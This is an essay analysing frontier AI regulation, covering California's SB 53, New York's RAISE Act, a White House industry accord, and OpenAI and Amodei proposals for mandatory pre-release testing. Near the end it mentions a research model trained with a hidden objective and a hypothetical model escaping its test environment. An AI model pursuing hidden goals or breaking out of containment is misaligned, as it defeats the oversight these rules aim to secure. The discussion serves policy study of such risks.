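California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take 100,000 H100 chips about a month at 40% of their top speed. Its main requirements apply to developers of these models whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and then follow it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk is far broader than irreversible disaster and includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion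 of damage. Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. SB 53 also protects employees who reveal dangers, and it explicitly covers risks from models that a company uses only internally.

A company breaks the law if it hides a risk or ignores its own framework, but it can comply by following a weak one. The maximum penalty for a violation is a tenth of the value that federal regulators place on one life, so any deterrent comes mostly from publicity. Publicity may still help, because employees, journalists and courts can check a company's conduct against its published promises.

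New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. The legislature's original version would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts would probably have had to compare risks with benefits to decide what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026.

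Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. Companies should monitor what their models can do and prevent them from hacking other systems, an internal team should verify that this works, an outside auditor should check again, and an independent committee of the board should oversee all of it. Trump called the accord "morally binding". In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in it and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but her question is a good one because the accord creates no regulator to decide who is qualified to audit.

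### Whether to go further

The Trump administration opposes robust regulation but accepts some guardrails if companies adopt them voluntarily. In May 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed with several developers to review models before release, and a June order formalized such reviews, according to EY. Trump had canceled signing an earlier draft because he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China, Fortune (2026) reported. At the signing of the September industry accord, the vice president again praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

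The best argument for this position is that officials know less about AI than the companies do, and a bad law is hard to repeal. An accord can also take effect the day the companies sign it. But a company can abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, as happened with OpenAI's pledge of computing power. The lead over China is a strong argument against long delays but a weak one against short tests. If the lead is four to eight months, a review that delays public releases by a few weeks would use up little of it, especially if the company can keep developing the next model in the meantime.

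OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for a federal law based on existing state laws, with yearly outside audits and protection for employees who report dangers. Once CAISI has enough expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and if the evaluation wasn't finished by the deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks.

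The deadline is a strength because it limits how much an understaffed agency could delay AI's benefits, but it also makes the test weakest when the agency is busiest. OpenAI writes that no single company should decide the pace of AI, but under its plan each company would still decide whether to release a model that had done badly in the evaluation.

In June 2026, Amodei went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants qualified third parties to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. He would let the government block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. He compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's power to ground unsafe airplanes. His later proposals on pace would add to these powers.

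The reason for a power to block releases is that a test prevents no harm if nobody has to act on the result. A company has the most to gain from releasing a dangerous model when that model is also very capable, so it should not make the final decision. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated tradeoffs, and says that laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the most important risks. He thinks those risks are now clear enough to test for.

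False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose 5% of new models are unsafe, and a test catches 90% of those but also fails 10% of safe ones. For every unsafe model the government blocked, it would block about two safe ones. The test would still be worthwhile if releasing an unsafe model does more than about twice as much harm as blocking a safe one. For a possible catastrophe it clearly would, but for ordinary misuse it might not. Aviation regulators learned from decades of crashes where to set their standards, and AI has no comparable record. Officials would also get more blame for a disaster than for a cure that arrived late, which could make them too cautious. And as with a risk ceiling, a government could abuse the power to block models. Amodei wants legal protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions, which would help with abuse but not with excessive caution.

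He also wants to loosen the rules for inventions made with AI's help. Drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he suggests that regulators prepare to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests and other experiments, once those predictions work. I think this is one of the most useful ideas in the debate. If it shortened the process by even one year, patients would gain far more time than they would lose to a two-month test of the underlying AI model.

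Support for mandatory testing is growing among companies. In December 2026, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* called for required government tests before the most advanced models are released, and for a debate about whether to ban the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft now agree that some testing, by government or an authorized tester, should be compulsory. OpenAI and Anthropic still disagree about who can block a release.

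### Making rules respond to evidence

Regulators can measure how good safety tests are, though they cannot directly observe whether a rule has lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in 260,000. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, while the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed. Regulators could run such trials regularly and publish the share of planted flaws that evaluators find, along with how many days each review delays a release. They could also require companies to publish their safety investment every year, which none of the four measures does. OpenAI's proposal to measure how much AI speeds up its own development would fill another gap.

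The same standard should apply to claimed benefits. If a company says that a delay will cost lives, it should identify the treatment, the patients and the remaining steps. A regulator could then let hospitals or vetted researchers use the model for that purpose while delaying the wider release.

Regular reviews matter because fixed thresholds go out of date. From January 2027, a California agency must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year. The EU's first full review of the AI Act is due in 2029, with later reviews every four years. If the length of the software tasks AI can handle keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow more than a hundredfold between two EU reviews. The Commission can adjust the 10²⁵ threshold sooner, but four years is too long to wait before reconsidering the Act's duties.

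Triggers would let a rule change without a new law. For example, if an unreleased model broke out of its test environment, the company might have to stop using it until outside evaluators had found the cause. A trigger should also be able to loosen a rule, perhaps by shortening reviews after a run of clean results. But the run would have to be long, because even with a perfect test, 20 clean reviews in a row are consistent with a serious flaw in as many as one model in seven, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that figure to 1% takes about 300 clean reviews, far more than the number of leading models that companies release in a year. For rare disasters, regulators would therefore need a better reason to relax a rule than a good record, such as evidence that researchers can reliably find and fix the flaws that would cause one.
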